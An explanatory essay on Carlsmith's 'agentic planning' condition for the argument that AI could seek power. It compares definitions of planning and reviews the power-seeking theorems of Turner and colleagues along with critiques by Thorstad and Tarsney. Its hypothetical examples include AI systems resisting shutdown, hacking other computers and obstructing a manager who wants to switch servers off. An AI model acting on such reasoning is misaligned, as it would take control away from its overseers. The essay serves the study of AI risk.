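# Agentic planning as a condition for AI power-seeking, and how to detect it

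## What is agentic planning?

Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. For example, a person who wants to be in San Francisco on Friday plans agentically when they work out which flight from New York arrives in time, buy the ticket and pack the night before. The term is used in the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control. Joe Carlsmith (2021) used it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to specify which systems one argument for that danger covers.

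Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises. In outline, building highly capable AI agents will become feasible, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Agents that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to deploy. Some deployed agents will then seek power (resources, options or influence) because it helps with most objectives, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. If this goes far enough, humanity will permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

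The argument concerns only systems that meet three conditions. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the model the system uses to plan represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the physical world. Carlsmith's rough check for strategic awareness is whether the system could use this model to answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, plans its moves, but its model covers only the Go board, so it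 has no strategic awareness. Another system could have a lot of accurate information about power but never use it to plan.

### Policies, language models and agents

The terms *policy* and *reinforcement learning* recur in the debate about which systems plan. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. It can be three lines of code or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. *Reinforcement learning* produces a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward measures how well the policy did but doesn't determine how the policy arrives at its actions.

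A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it produces only text. A *scaffolded agent* is a language model inside a program that turns its text into actions. The program gives the model instructions, a memory of earlier steps, and tools such as a web browser. It then repeatedly carries out the commands the model writes and feeds back the results.

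All four labels describe how people built a system or what they attached to it, not whether it plans. To determine that, we need a more exact definition of planning.

### The pattern and the standard

Carlsmith's paradigm example of agentic planning is a familiar kind of human thought, such as planning a trip and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. In his account, a planner uses a model of how actions cause outcomes (its world model) to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria (its objectives). The objectives may be quite complicated.

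Carlsmith gives no formula, but the pattern is easy to write down. Let *s* be the present situation, *a* an action open to the system, *M*(*s*, *a*) the outcome that the model predicts, and *R* the rating of that outcome. The planner chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a R(M(s,a)).$$

Some algorithms do this literally, by searching forward through possible sequences of actions or by working backwards from a desired outcome to something they can do now.

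The pattern is useful for prediction because its two parts have different roles. If the traveller learns that the pilots are on strike, *M* changes and she looks up trains. If she learns that the meeting has moved to Chicago, *R* changes and she buys a different ticket. An observer who knows what she believes and what she wants can predict what she will do in new circumstances much better than one who has only a record of her past trips.

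Some people doubt that human beings really do (a) and (b), let alone run anything like a formal search. Carlsmith requires only that people do something *close enough* to this pattern to justify using it to predict their behaviour, at least sometimes. He applies the same standard to machines, whatever algorithm or form of representation they use. He describes systems that meet it as actually planning, because any remaining difference between planning and behaving just like a planner does not, by hypothesis, affect the predictions.

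The risk argument depends on predictions about situations a system has not met before, especially ones where it could gain real-world power. A system might behave as a planner would on every task its developers have tried, and then behave differently on the first unfamiliar one. Its behavior on the familiar tasks would then justify predictions only about those tasks.

Carlsmith spells out at some length what he does not require. The exemptions that matter most are these:

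- The system need not contain an explicit objective function, that is, a formula somewhere inside it that scores outcomes.
- It need not be helpful to describe the system as maximising expected utility (always choosing the action with the best probability-weighted result on a single consistent scale).
- The objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant from one circumstance to another.
- The planner need not be a single undivided system. Many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself, can make up a planner between them.

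He adds that a planner need not plan all the time, learn after training, or pursue anything between assigned tasks. A system that can only answer questions may count as a planner, and so may one that plans only how to distribute its own computing effort. It may also be hard to tell from outside whether a system is planning.

These exemptions make the condition broad, which limits what we can conclude when a system meets it. A chess program that plans only to the end of a game fully satisfies the definition, though it has no use for money or computing power. Carlsmith later drew finer distinctions in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He separates the *capability* to plan from *planning-driven behaviour*, meaning behaviour that planning actually produces. He also moves concern for outcomes, and a time horizon long enough to acquire and use power, into a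 separate group of conditions on a system's motivations.

### Carlsmith's own cases

The systems that Carlsmith counted as agentic planners in 2021 include DeepMind's AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, and MuZero, which learns a model of a game to plan its moves. He also counted various self-driving cars, at least as he understood them to work.

Thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill, forest fires and robots that twitch at random do not qualify as agentic planners. Many proposed definitions of agency would count a forest fire as an agent, because it spreads around obstacles and tends to burn whatever is there, and so brings about one type of outcome fairly robustly. On Carlsmith's account, it does not qualify because nothing in a fire resembles a model of what will happen if it spreads left rather than right. He stresses the word "planning" partly for this reason. People readily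 say that a microwave is trying to warm the food, but few would say that it plans to.

He left open whether two systems plan in this sense. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game *StarCraft*, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but it seemed unclear to him whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. He was also unsure about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, because a model trained to predict text might do something like planning as it generates the text, and this might not be apparent from the text alone.

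A system that only *generates* a plan is not a planner, because a planner has to choose its output for the sake of what that output will bring about. Suppose someone gives a language model the opening words of an excellent business plan and the model completes it. The output describes actions, outcomes and objectives, but they belong to an imagined company. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith makes the same point about a model that someone asks for a business plan. He says the model is not choosing its words by predicting their consequences and comparing how much it prefers each one. By then, though, he thought that existing AI agents did meet the planning conditions "at least in weak forms". He states this as an opinion and gives no test for it.

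### A squirrel burying nuts

AlphaGo and thermostats are easy to classify partly because we can see how they work. AlphaGo's designers wrote its search procedure themselves, and a thermostat is too simple to contain one. It is harder to decide whether a system counts as planning when its workings are hidden or when the planning happened outside the system.

Squirrels store food in autumn and eat it in winter. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley attribute this to instinct in *Instinct vs. Insight*, an excerpt from their 2022 book on foresight in nature, because even young squirrels that have never lived through a winter store food. Natural selection favoured ancestors that stored food, so squirrels prepare for winter without thinking about it. A squirrel that foresaw its own hunger would do the same, so the pattern of model and objective predicts the behaviour well even if the behaviour is instinctive.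 The gut bacterium *E. coli*, a much simpler organism, also prepares without foresight, switching on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches the part of the gut where maltose is plentiful.

We can recognise such behaviour because it doesn't adapt when circumstances change. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway through, she still completes the movement. She will also roll in a cube-shaped toy. The objective "get the egg back into the nest" would usually predict her behaviour correctly, but it would fail in these two cases.

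Yet stored behaviour can be less rigid than the goose suggests. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* (2014) accepts that many of the movements used to bury food are innate, but notes that an animal still has to decide how much time and energy to spend on each item. Fox squirrels adjust their effort to the food's value and scarcity. An inherited rule can include many conditions, so sensitivity to costs and benefits does not by itself show that an animal is working out consequences.

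Western scrub-jays come closer to showing planning. *Time in mind*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment in which eight birds learned that one room provided breakfast and another did not. During this phase they had only powdered food, which they could not store, so they could not be rewarded for storing. Then one evening, without warning, they received whole food items. They stored an average of about 16.3 in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other, although they were not hungry. They seem to have been preparing for the next morning. But eight birds is a small sample, and *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review from 2024, reports that Canada jays did not show the effect, that critics deny such experiments show human-like foresight, and that some related results have failed to replicate. It is probably fair to call the scrub-jay a plausible planner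 and the young squirrel's hoarding a poor example of planning.

### A giant look-up table

A hypothetical chess program has a table that lists, for every legal position, the move that the strongest available engine would choose after a long search. The program looks up the current position and plays the listed move.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, discusses the general doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Two systems could do the same things, and would have done the same things in any other circumstances, yet differ in how they get from input to behaviour. Block's example was a machine that held a conversation by looking up each reply.

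The chess table is a hard case for Carlsmith's account. When it plays, nothing in it models the game or compares outcomes, so it seems to lack both (a) and (b). But it is built to make the same moves as the engine, and anyone who predicts its moves by assuming that it looks ahead and wants to win will be right every time. The table qualifies if being "close enough" to the pattern only requires supporting the same predictions, but not if it also requires a similar process. Because Carlsmith places no constraints on the algorithm, it is unclear how the process would have to be similar.

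The awkwardness matters less in practice than it seems to, because the table is equivalent to the engine only over the positions it covers. If the rules change so that knights move differently, an engine given the new rule will search with it, while the table will keep returning moves for the old game. One could add entries for every possible variant of chess and every way of announcing a variant, but nobody could fill even the original table, and a complete table for open-world tasks is out of the question. Any stored set of answers that physically exists covers only some situations, and outside those, predictions from the planning pattern fail.

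### A network that has absorbed a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a system that falls between the engine and the table, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human chess games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through future moves, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies modern language models, to reproduce these estimates, about 15 billion in total. "Amortized" means that the search is done once, during training, and the network uses the results afterwards.

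The program has the network estimate the value of each legal move in the current position, then plays the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't search through later positions. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counts only if the entire sequence of moves is correct.

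Memorizing particular positions cannot explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in it. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The network still plays worse than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Its rating against other programs was 2299, while that version of Stockfish reached 2713 and solved 99.8% of the puzzles.

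Other engines in the same comparison played well using only what their networks had learned in training, but considerably better when they also searched before each move. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero had a tournament rating of 2418 when it relied on its value network alone and 2858 when it also ran 400 simulated continuations before each move. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 440 points higher is expected to score about 93% of the available points. AlphaZero was rated 1992 without search and 2470 with it.

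Ruoss and colleagues trained three versions of the searchless network, and small differences between them affect how clearly each one plans. One outputs a move directly. Another, which produced the results above, rates each legal move. The third rates positions. The program uses the rules of chess to generate every position that a single move can reach, then picks the one that the network rates worst for the opponent. This third version closely fits Carlsmith's pattern, since the rules link actions to outcomes and the network rates the outcomes, but its explicit look-ahead is only one move deep. In the version that rates moves, nothing outside the network represents the outcome of a move. The network may predict something like that outcome internally, across the 16 layers of computation that each evaluation passes through, or it may only apply an elaborate set of rules of thumb, and we cannot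 tell which from its win rate.

### Working it out now, or having it stored

The squirrel, the table and the network all raise the question of when the consequences of actions were worked out. *Decision-time planning* means working out the consequences of possible actions at the moment of choosing, as Stockfish does. A *stored solution* is a good response that was fixed earlier, for example by training or evolution, and that the system produces without working out consequences when it acts. The squirrel's hoarding is a stored solution that natural selection arrived at over many generations, without a planner. The moves in the table are also stored solutions, but a planner originally worked them out.

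Evan Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a toy model of which of the two a training process is likely to produce. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Suppose that a task comes in *N* variants, each of which calls for a completely different policy, and that training has *P* bits to spend. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a system that performs *x* bits of optimisation for itself whenever it meets a variant. It must spread the rest over all the variants. Each variant then receives

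$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. If each further bit of run-time optimisation costs training more than the last, the best value of *x* lies where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. With a single variant, training should stop adding run-time optimisation as soon as another bit of it costs more than one bit of training. With a million variants it is worth paying up to a million. Varied environments thus favour systems that work things out on the spot, and narrow ones favour stored solutions.

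Pressure towards simplicity can also lead to planning. A list of every turn through one long maze is longer than a short general method for finding a path through any maze. A training process that selects for compact programs might therefore produce the general method even if training used only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. The weakest is probably that each variant needs a completely different policy, because a network can use what chess positions have in common instead of solving each one from scratch. In 2019 the same team thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. The 2024 network plays very well, but it supports their view only if it searches in this way internally.

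The two categories also occur together. A person choosing a route home relies on habit for most of the turns and works out only the detour. Leela's search uses stored evaluations to decide which lines to look at. Carlsmith warns against relying much on the contrast between planning and "heuristics". Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex and planning a trip is not, but all complex thought consists of many simple steps, so finding simple if-then rules in a system does not settle whether it is planning.

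### Planning comes in degrees

Carlsmith describes similarity to his paradigm as a spectrum with several dimensions. Three of them matter for the risk argument.

One is the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the consequences that affect a choice lie. The chess program that generates positions explicitly looks one move ahead, while Stockfish looks many moves ahead. The horizon is easy to misjudge, because the one-move program uses ratings from Stockfish, which reflect consequences many moves later. A stored solution can also serve an end that is several months away, as the squirrel's does.

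Breadth is how much of the world the model covers. AlphaGo's model covers the 361 points of a Go board, while a self-driving car's covers roads, vehicles and a map. A model that covers people, companies, computers and the system's own off switch raises different safety concerns, even if the system plans much less deeply than AlphaGo.

Flexibility is the ability to adjust a plan when circumstances change. Suddendorf and colleagues describe two bottlenose dolphins at Disney World that adjusted in one task but not in another. The dolphins had learned to drop four weights into a box to get a fish. When the experimenters moved the weights nearly 150 feet away, the dolphins began to carry several at once, which takes some thought about the journey. In the other task, they had to drop in one weight and then poke a stick into the box within about fifteen seconds. When the stick was more than 80 feet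 away, they dropped the weight first, swam for the stick, came back too late, and eventually gave up. Fetching the stick first would have solved the problem. Whether dolphins plan has no useful yes-or-no answer here, but these two did not reorder the steps of a routine they had learned.

### Two rival definitions

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Behaviour can't settle the question because one can always find *some* objective that a system's behaviour maximises. A bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for an object that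 would keep water in the bottle.

The definition settles cases that Carlsmith's leaves unclear. A table that stores a separate answer for every input is never an optimizer, however well it plays. The searchless chess network is an optimizer only if it turns out to perform a search internally. But the definition also covers things that few would call agents. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well, so it is an optimizer even though it has no model of the world in which it acts. The definition also may not cover human beings, whom Hubinger and colleagues take as a central example, because it is far from clear that a brain explicitly represents any objective function. Carlsmith dropped that requirement partly in response to their paper. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise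 definition of "optimizer" exists, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo published an analysis in 2020 that Carlsmith names as probably the closest to his own. Ngo describes goal-directedness as a combination of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent, with no sharp boundary: self-awareness (representing itself as part of the world it affects), planning (considering many possible courses of action, including long ones), consequentialism (choosing among them by the value of their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to effects distant in space or time), coherence (internal unity behind the plan it judges best) and flexibility (revising the plan as things change). A calculator has none of these abilities, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion has a little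 consequentialism and not much of the others.

The table below applies the three accounts to the cases where their results differ. Carlsmith judged AlphaGo and AlphaStar, and Ngo judged AlphaStar and gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues judged look-up tables, gradient descent and game-playing programs with a built-in tree search, a category that includes AlphaGo. Every other entry is an inference from what they wrote.

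| Case | Carlsmith | Hubinger and colleagues | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Planner | Optimizer, through its built-in search | Strong on planning, no self-awareness, tiny scale |
| AlphaStar | Open question | Depends on what happens inside | Probably competent without goals of its own |
| Young squirrel storing food | Not a planner, since the behaviour is fixed | Not an optimizer in this behaviour | Little or no planning in this behaviour |
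| Complete look-up table | Planner, if matching predictions are enough | Never an optimizer | No planning, since it considers no alternatives |
| Searchless chess network | Depends how far the predictions hold | Optimizer only if it searches internally | Competent play, degree of planning unknown |
| Gradient descent | Doubtful, since it has no world model | Optimizer | A local optimiser, unlike a goal-directed planner |

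Ngo's list is useful because it shows *how* a system falls short of dangerous agency. AlphaGo might fall far short because it lacks scale, and a language model with broad knowledge might do so because it lacks consequentialism. A single verdict of "not an agent" would hide that difference. The list also combines things that Carlsmith separates. Self-awareness and scale have more to do with strategic awareness, and with the conditions on motivation that he added in 2025, than with planning itself. The drawback of the list is that its six scores don't set a threshold for concern.

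Carlsmith's standard is probably the right starting point for assessing risk. The argument about power-seeking is about what certain systems will do, and a system that behaves that way without an explicit objective function is no less dangerous. However, Carlsmith himself lists muddiness about these concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. One practical difficulty is that his standard depends on predictions about situations nobody has observed yet, and a system that does well in familiar situations could be relying on planning, stored solutions or some mixture. The mechanism in Hubinger and colleagues' definition can serve as evidence here. If researchers find a system working out consequences internally and choosing by them, they have a reason to expect it to keep doing so in new situations. They have no such reason if the system merely stores good responses,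 and its behaviour outside its training range could then be clumsy, harmless or harmful in ways that have little to do with any objective.

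## Why would power-seeking depend on planning?

Carlsmith made agentic planning a condition of the risk argument because his main reason for expecting AI systems to seek power depends on it. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that chooses actions for their consequences will tend to choose some that bring it power. A system that chooses actions in some other way might never choose such actions, however useful power would be.

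He singles out power-seeking because people could probably contain most other failures. Contamination from a melted-down reactor is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable system trying to keep its power would. In one of his examples, an AI system runs an electricity grid that should serve towns A and B, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the operators can see the problem and fix it. It would be far more serious if the system hacked into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resisted the operators' attempts to take it off the grid.

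### The argument in steps

The prediction concerns a particular circumstance, which Carlsmith calls C, and has three conditions:

1. In C, the system would be planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, meaning one that leads to behaviour its designers did not intend.
2. Seeking power in C would promote that objective.
3. The model that the system plans with puts it in a position to recognise this.

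If all three hold, he thinks we should expect the system to seek power in C by default.

The least controversial part of the argument is that power is useful. Carlsmith regards this as true almost by definition, since more power means more options, and more options make it more likely that one of them is good. He takes a list of examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: staying in operation, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. The system doesn't have to value any of these for its own sake.

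But an agent won't seek power just because power would be useful to it. Planning connects that usefulness to action. A squirrel with access to a nut warehouse could survive any winter, but its inherited routine for burying nuts doesn't respond to warehouses. A planner would use its model to predict what would follow from getting into the warehouse, find that the outcome scores highly under its objective, and go in, even if nothing like this had ever happened to it before.

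### A detour for a resource

A small example shows how this works and when it fails. Suppose a system can attempt a task directly, which takes 3 steps and succeeds with probability 0.6. Alternatively, it can first collect a resource, such as extra computing power. This route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. As is usual in reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the value of a reward for every step of delay. The two routes are then worth

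$$V_{\text{direct}} = 0.6\,\gamma^3, \qquad V_{\text{detour}} = 0.9\,\gamma^5.$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the direct route is worth 0.514 and the detour 0.696, so a planner takes the detour to collect the resource. With γ = 0.7, the direct route is worth 0.206 and the detour 0.151, so it goes straight to the task. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.816, where 0.9γ² equals 0.6.

The objective does not include computing power. The patient planner collects it only because its model links the resource to a better chance of success. Without that link, the planner would treat the detour as two wasted steps and ignore the resource at any discount factor.

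Suppose developers train a policy in an environment without the resource, which appears only after deployment. The direct route was the only one available during training, so training never rewarded a detour. If the policy is a stored solution, it may still take the direct route past the resource, even with a discount factor of 0.95, because the discount factor affected the policy only during training. A planner whose model covers the resource could take the detour the first time it encounters the resource.

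If the resource had been there during training, the stored policy could have learned the detour by trial and error without representing why it helps. Carlsmith mentions OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned to take control of blocks and ramps even though they got no reward for the objects themselves, and he is unsure how much planning to attribute to the agents. So planning makes the most difference to forms of power that a system had no chance to practise taking. For most systems, these probably include control over people and institutions.

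### Optimal policies, however computed

The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking don't assume planning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy beats on reward. In its formalism, a policy is a look-up table that assigns an action to every state. The theorems apply to any optimal table, whether a search computes each entry when it is needed or someone wrote them all down in advance.

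The setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each state. The agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues hold everything except the rewards constant and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

"Most" has an exact meaning here. A reward function's rewards can be shuffled among the states in every possible way, and each shuffle gives a new version of the function. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for any starting reward function, it is better than the other under at least as many of these versions as it is worse.

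Suppose an agent can go left or right. Every future available on the left has a counterpart on the right, and the right also offers some extra ones. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better. The extra futures can only add to the reward functions that favor right, so at least as many favor right as favor left. This holds for every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

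Another theorem needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case in which γ reaches 1. These agents tend to end up in whichever region offers more ways to continue indefinitely. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. If a robot could settle permanently in any of ten states with ten different rewards, and one of them was shutdown, shutdown would be the best state in only a tenth of the shuffles. Similarly, most reward functions in the video game *Pac-Man* make it optimal to avoid immediate death, although most of them look nothing like the game's score.

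Turner and colleagues also define power itself, as the average over possible reward functions of how well the agent could do from a given state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here *V\*<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, γ) is the expected total discounted reward from following an optimal policy from state *s* when the reward function is *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, while a state from which the agent can choose the better of two states to stay in permanently has power 2/3.

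An optimal action can lead to less power, in this sense, than another available action. An appendix describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. A state's average value can be high because the state is extremely good for a minority of reward functions.

The discount factor matters here, as it did in the detour example. With γ = 0, an agent cares only about the very next state, so if all rewards come independently from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best, whatever lies beyond them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the claim closest to the worry about AI, which is that optimal policies will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor is close to 1. They also warn that trained policies are rarely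 optimal, that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the situation, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes a random shuffle a poor guide to what they will choose.

Planning isn't strictly necessary for power-seeking, because a stored optimal policy would seek power wherever that was optimal. But the policy trained without the resource was optimal only for its training environment, so it stopped being optimal when the resource appeared. Storing a policy that is optimal throughout the real world is no more feasible than storing the complete chess table, so a system that is good at gaining power in unfamiliar situations probably has to plan.

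### An argument from generalisation

Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that drops planning and objectives, and doesn't depend on any claims about what goes on inside the system. It starts with a system whose behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behaviour to generalise to circumstance C, and seeking power in C would promote the same type of outcome, then we should expect the system to seek power in C.

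A system might keep a company's servers running through disk failures, power cuts and surges in traffic. If "keep the servers running" is the pattern that generalises, the system will obstruct a manager who decides to switch them off, just as it worked around the power cuts.

The argument depends on whether the pattern extends to C. Carlsmith finds this plausible if training has optimised the system over enough different circumstances. But besides training for results, developers penalise any power-seeking they can see. The server system has always kept the machines running and always let managers do as they liked, so we can't tell from its record which habit would win the first time the two conflict. Carlsmith therefore thinks that penalising power-seeking in training weakens the case for expecting it in C. In 2021, he thought the argument was strongest when it relied on expecting something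 like planning to develop.

The two versions may be closer than they look. A system that can bring about one type of outcome in very many circumstances may need something like planning to do so. Carlsmith recognises that training against visible power-seeking also creates uncertainty about planners. Still, planning can give us a reason to expect power-seeking even from a system with a good track record. If the server system compares options by their predicted results, and blocking the manager leads to the result it rates highest, we can explain why it would block the manager even though it has never blocked anyone before.

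### Planners that leave power alone

Meeting the planning condition does not guarantee power-seeking. Carlsmith considers a version of the grid system that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He accepts that such systems are possible because he takes instrumental convergence to be an empirical claim about how planners usually behave. Ordinary training might produce them, since it will presumably penalize visible power-seeking and perhaps the thinking that leads to it. He says it would be great news if they turned out to be easy to build.

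Carlsmith doubts that a system would overlook only the options that involve gaining power. The system has a broad and accurate model of the world, including the effects of gaining power, and it uses that model to pursue an objective that power would serve. Yet its planning must pass over these options every time, which to Carlsmith feels like "a delicate dance". One reply, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel, is that people do something similar, because they rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want. Carlsmith answers that murder rarely serves people's objectives, since they are against it and it tends to have bad consequences for them, so they lose nothing by not thinking about it. He expects that people do consider it more often where it would serve them, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless place.

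This is, as he says, an intuition about what training can achieve. The detour example gives it some support. A planner with γ = 0.95 that refuses to consider the resource loses 0.182 in expected value each time. Training that rewards success at the task will therefore discourage the refusal, unless developers catch and penalise most of the violations. The argument does not settle how well they could do this in practice.

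A planner might also consider a power-seeking plan and reject it because its objectives rate such plans very low. Carlsmith thinks this can be hard to distinguish from not considering the plan, and he expects such objectives to be about as hard to instil as good objectives in general.

Short horizons provide another exception. The planner with γ = 0.7 correctly predicted what the resource would do and still left it alone. But a short horizon only rules out seeking power that takes a long time to become useful. If the detour took 4 steps instead of 5, its value at γ = 0.7 would be 0.216, slightly more than the 0.206 of the direct route, and the planner would take it.

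Humans can plan and have strategic awareness, yet most of them don't try to seize power. Carlsmith argues that power-seeking also depends on an agent's abilities and circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and will probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People are also constrained by others of roughly equal ability, by laws, and by their own moral commitments. An AI system with superhuman abilities might be able to gain a lot of power with about as little effort as crossing the street.

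Power would be useful to a planner whatever its history. This answers some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who attribute the human desire for power to evolution, which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith finds it a stronger objection that evolution had no goal of producing creatures that don't seek power, whereas AI developers can try to build systems that don't.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

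The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the argument often prove a weak claim and then use a strong one. He distinguishes three:

- **Goal Realization**: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
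- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad hopes to be paid every month because money would help him with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Agents generally have several goals, and they need not sacrifice the others to pursue one.

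Suppose that the resource in the detour example belongs to someone else and that the system's objectives count taking it as a loss of 0.1. With γ = 0.95, the detour is now worth 0.596, still more than the direct route's 0.514, so the system takes the resource. If the loss is 0.2, the detour is worth only 0.496 and the system leaves the resource alone. The resource is equally useful in both cases, so the system's choice depends on how large a loss its objectives assign to taking it from its owner.

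The first of Thorstad's three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to establish the catastrophic claim is that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown is harder to stop if it is already trying to disempower humanity, but that doesn't show that it will try. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want such a position to save the whales.

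Thorstad also describes a trick that would prevent most power-seeking if the theorems predicted real behaviour. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the whole problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second view, which would mean that the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether agents will choose to go there.

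Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling of an agent's values. Most rearrangements of those values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it actually has, so the rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't think it was mere luck that he has these values rather than the reverse, and he expects the same to be true of an intelligent system with a reasonable ability to learn values.

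The point about shuffling seems right as a criticism of the theorems, and Turner and colleagues concede part of it when they note that designers choose rewards on purpose. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't involve shuffling and starts from a system that already has a problematic objective. The dispute there is about how problematic the objective has to be. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned in a sense, but on Thorstad's account it would endanger humanity only if it also gave far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or valued some goal enough to outweigh it. He doubts that training will go that badly wrong. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.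 This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to which outcomes it would plan for when it acts.

### When the prediction holds

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is a convergent goal. He asks what we can predict about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its final goals. In his model, the agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, assigns a utility to each final outcome, and always maximises expected utility. Its utilities are random in a weak sense: no outcome has an advantage over any other, no pattern of utilities is impossible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

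Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If the agent must choose between situations A and B, how confidently we can predict its choice depends on how the range it would have in A compares with the range it would have in B.

| How A's range compares with B's | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Includes everything in B's range and more | More likely to choose A |
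| Extends beyond B's range in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| Includes B's range and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| Extends beyond B's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose A |

Resources such as money, energy and computing power expand an agent's options in nearly every way. When a resource does this, the agent will take it if it is free and will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

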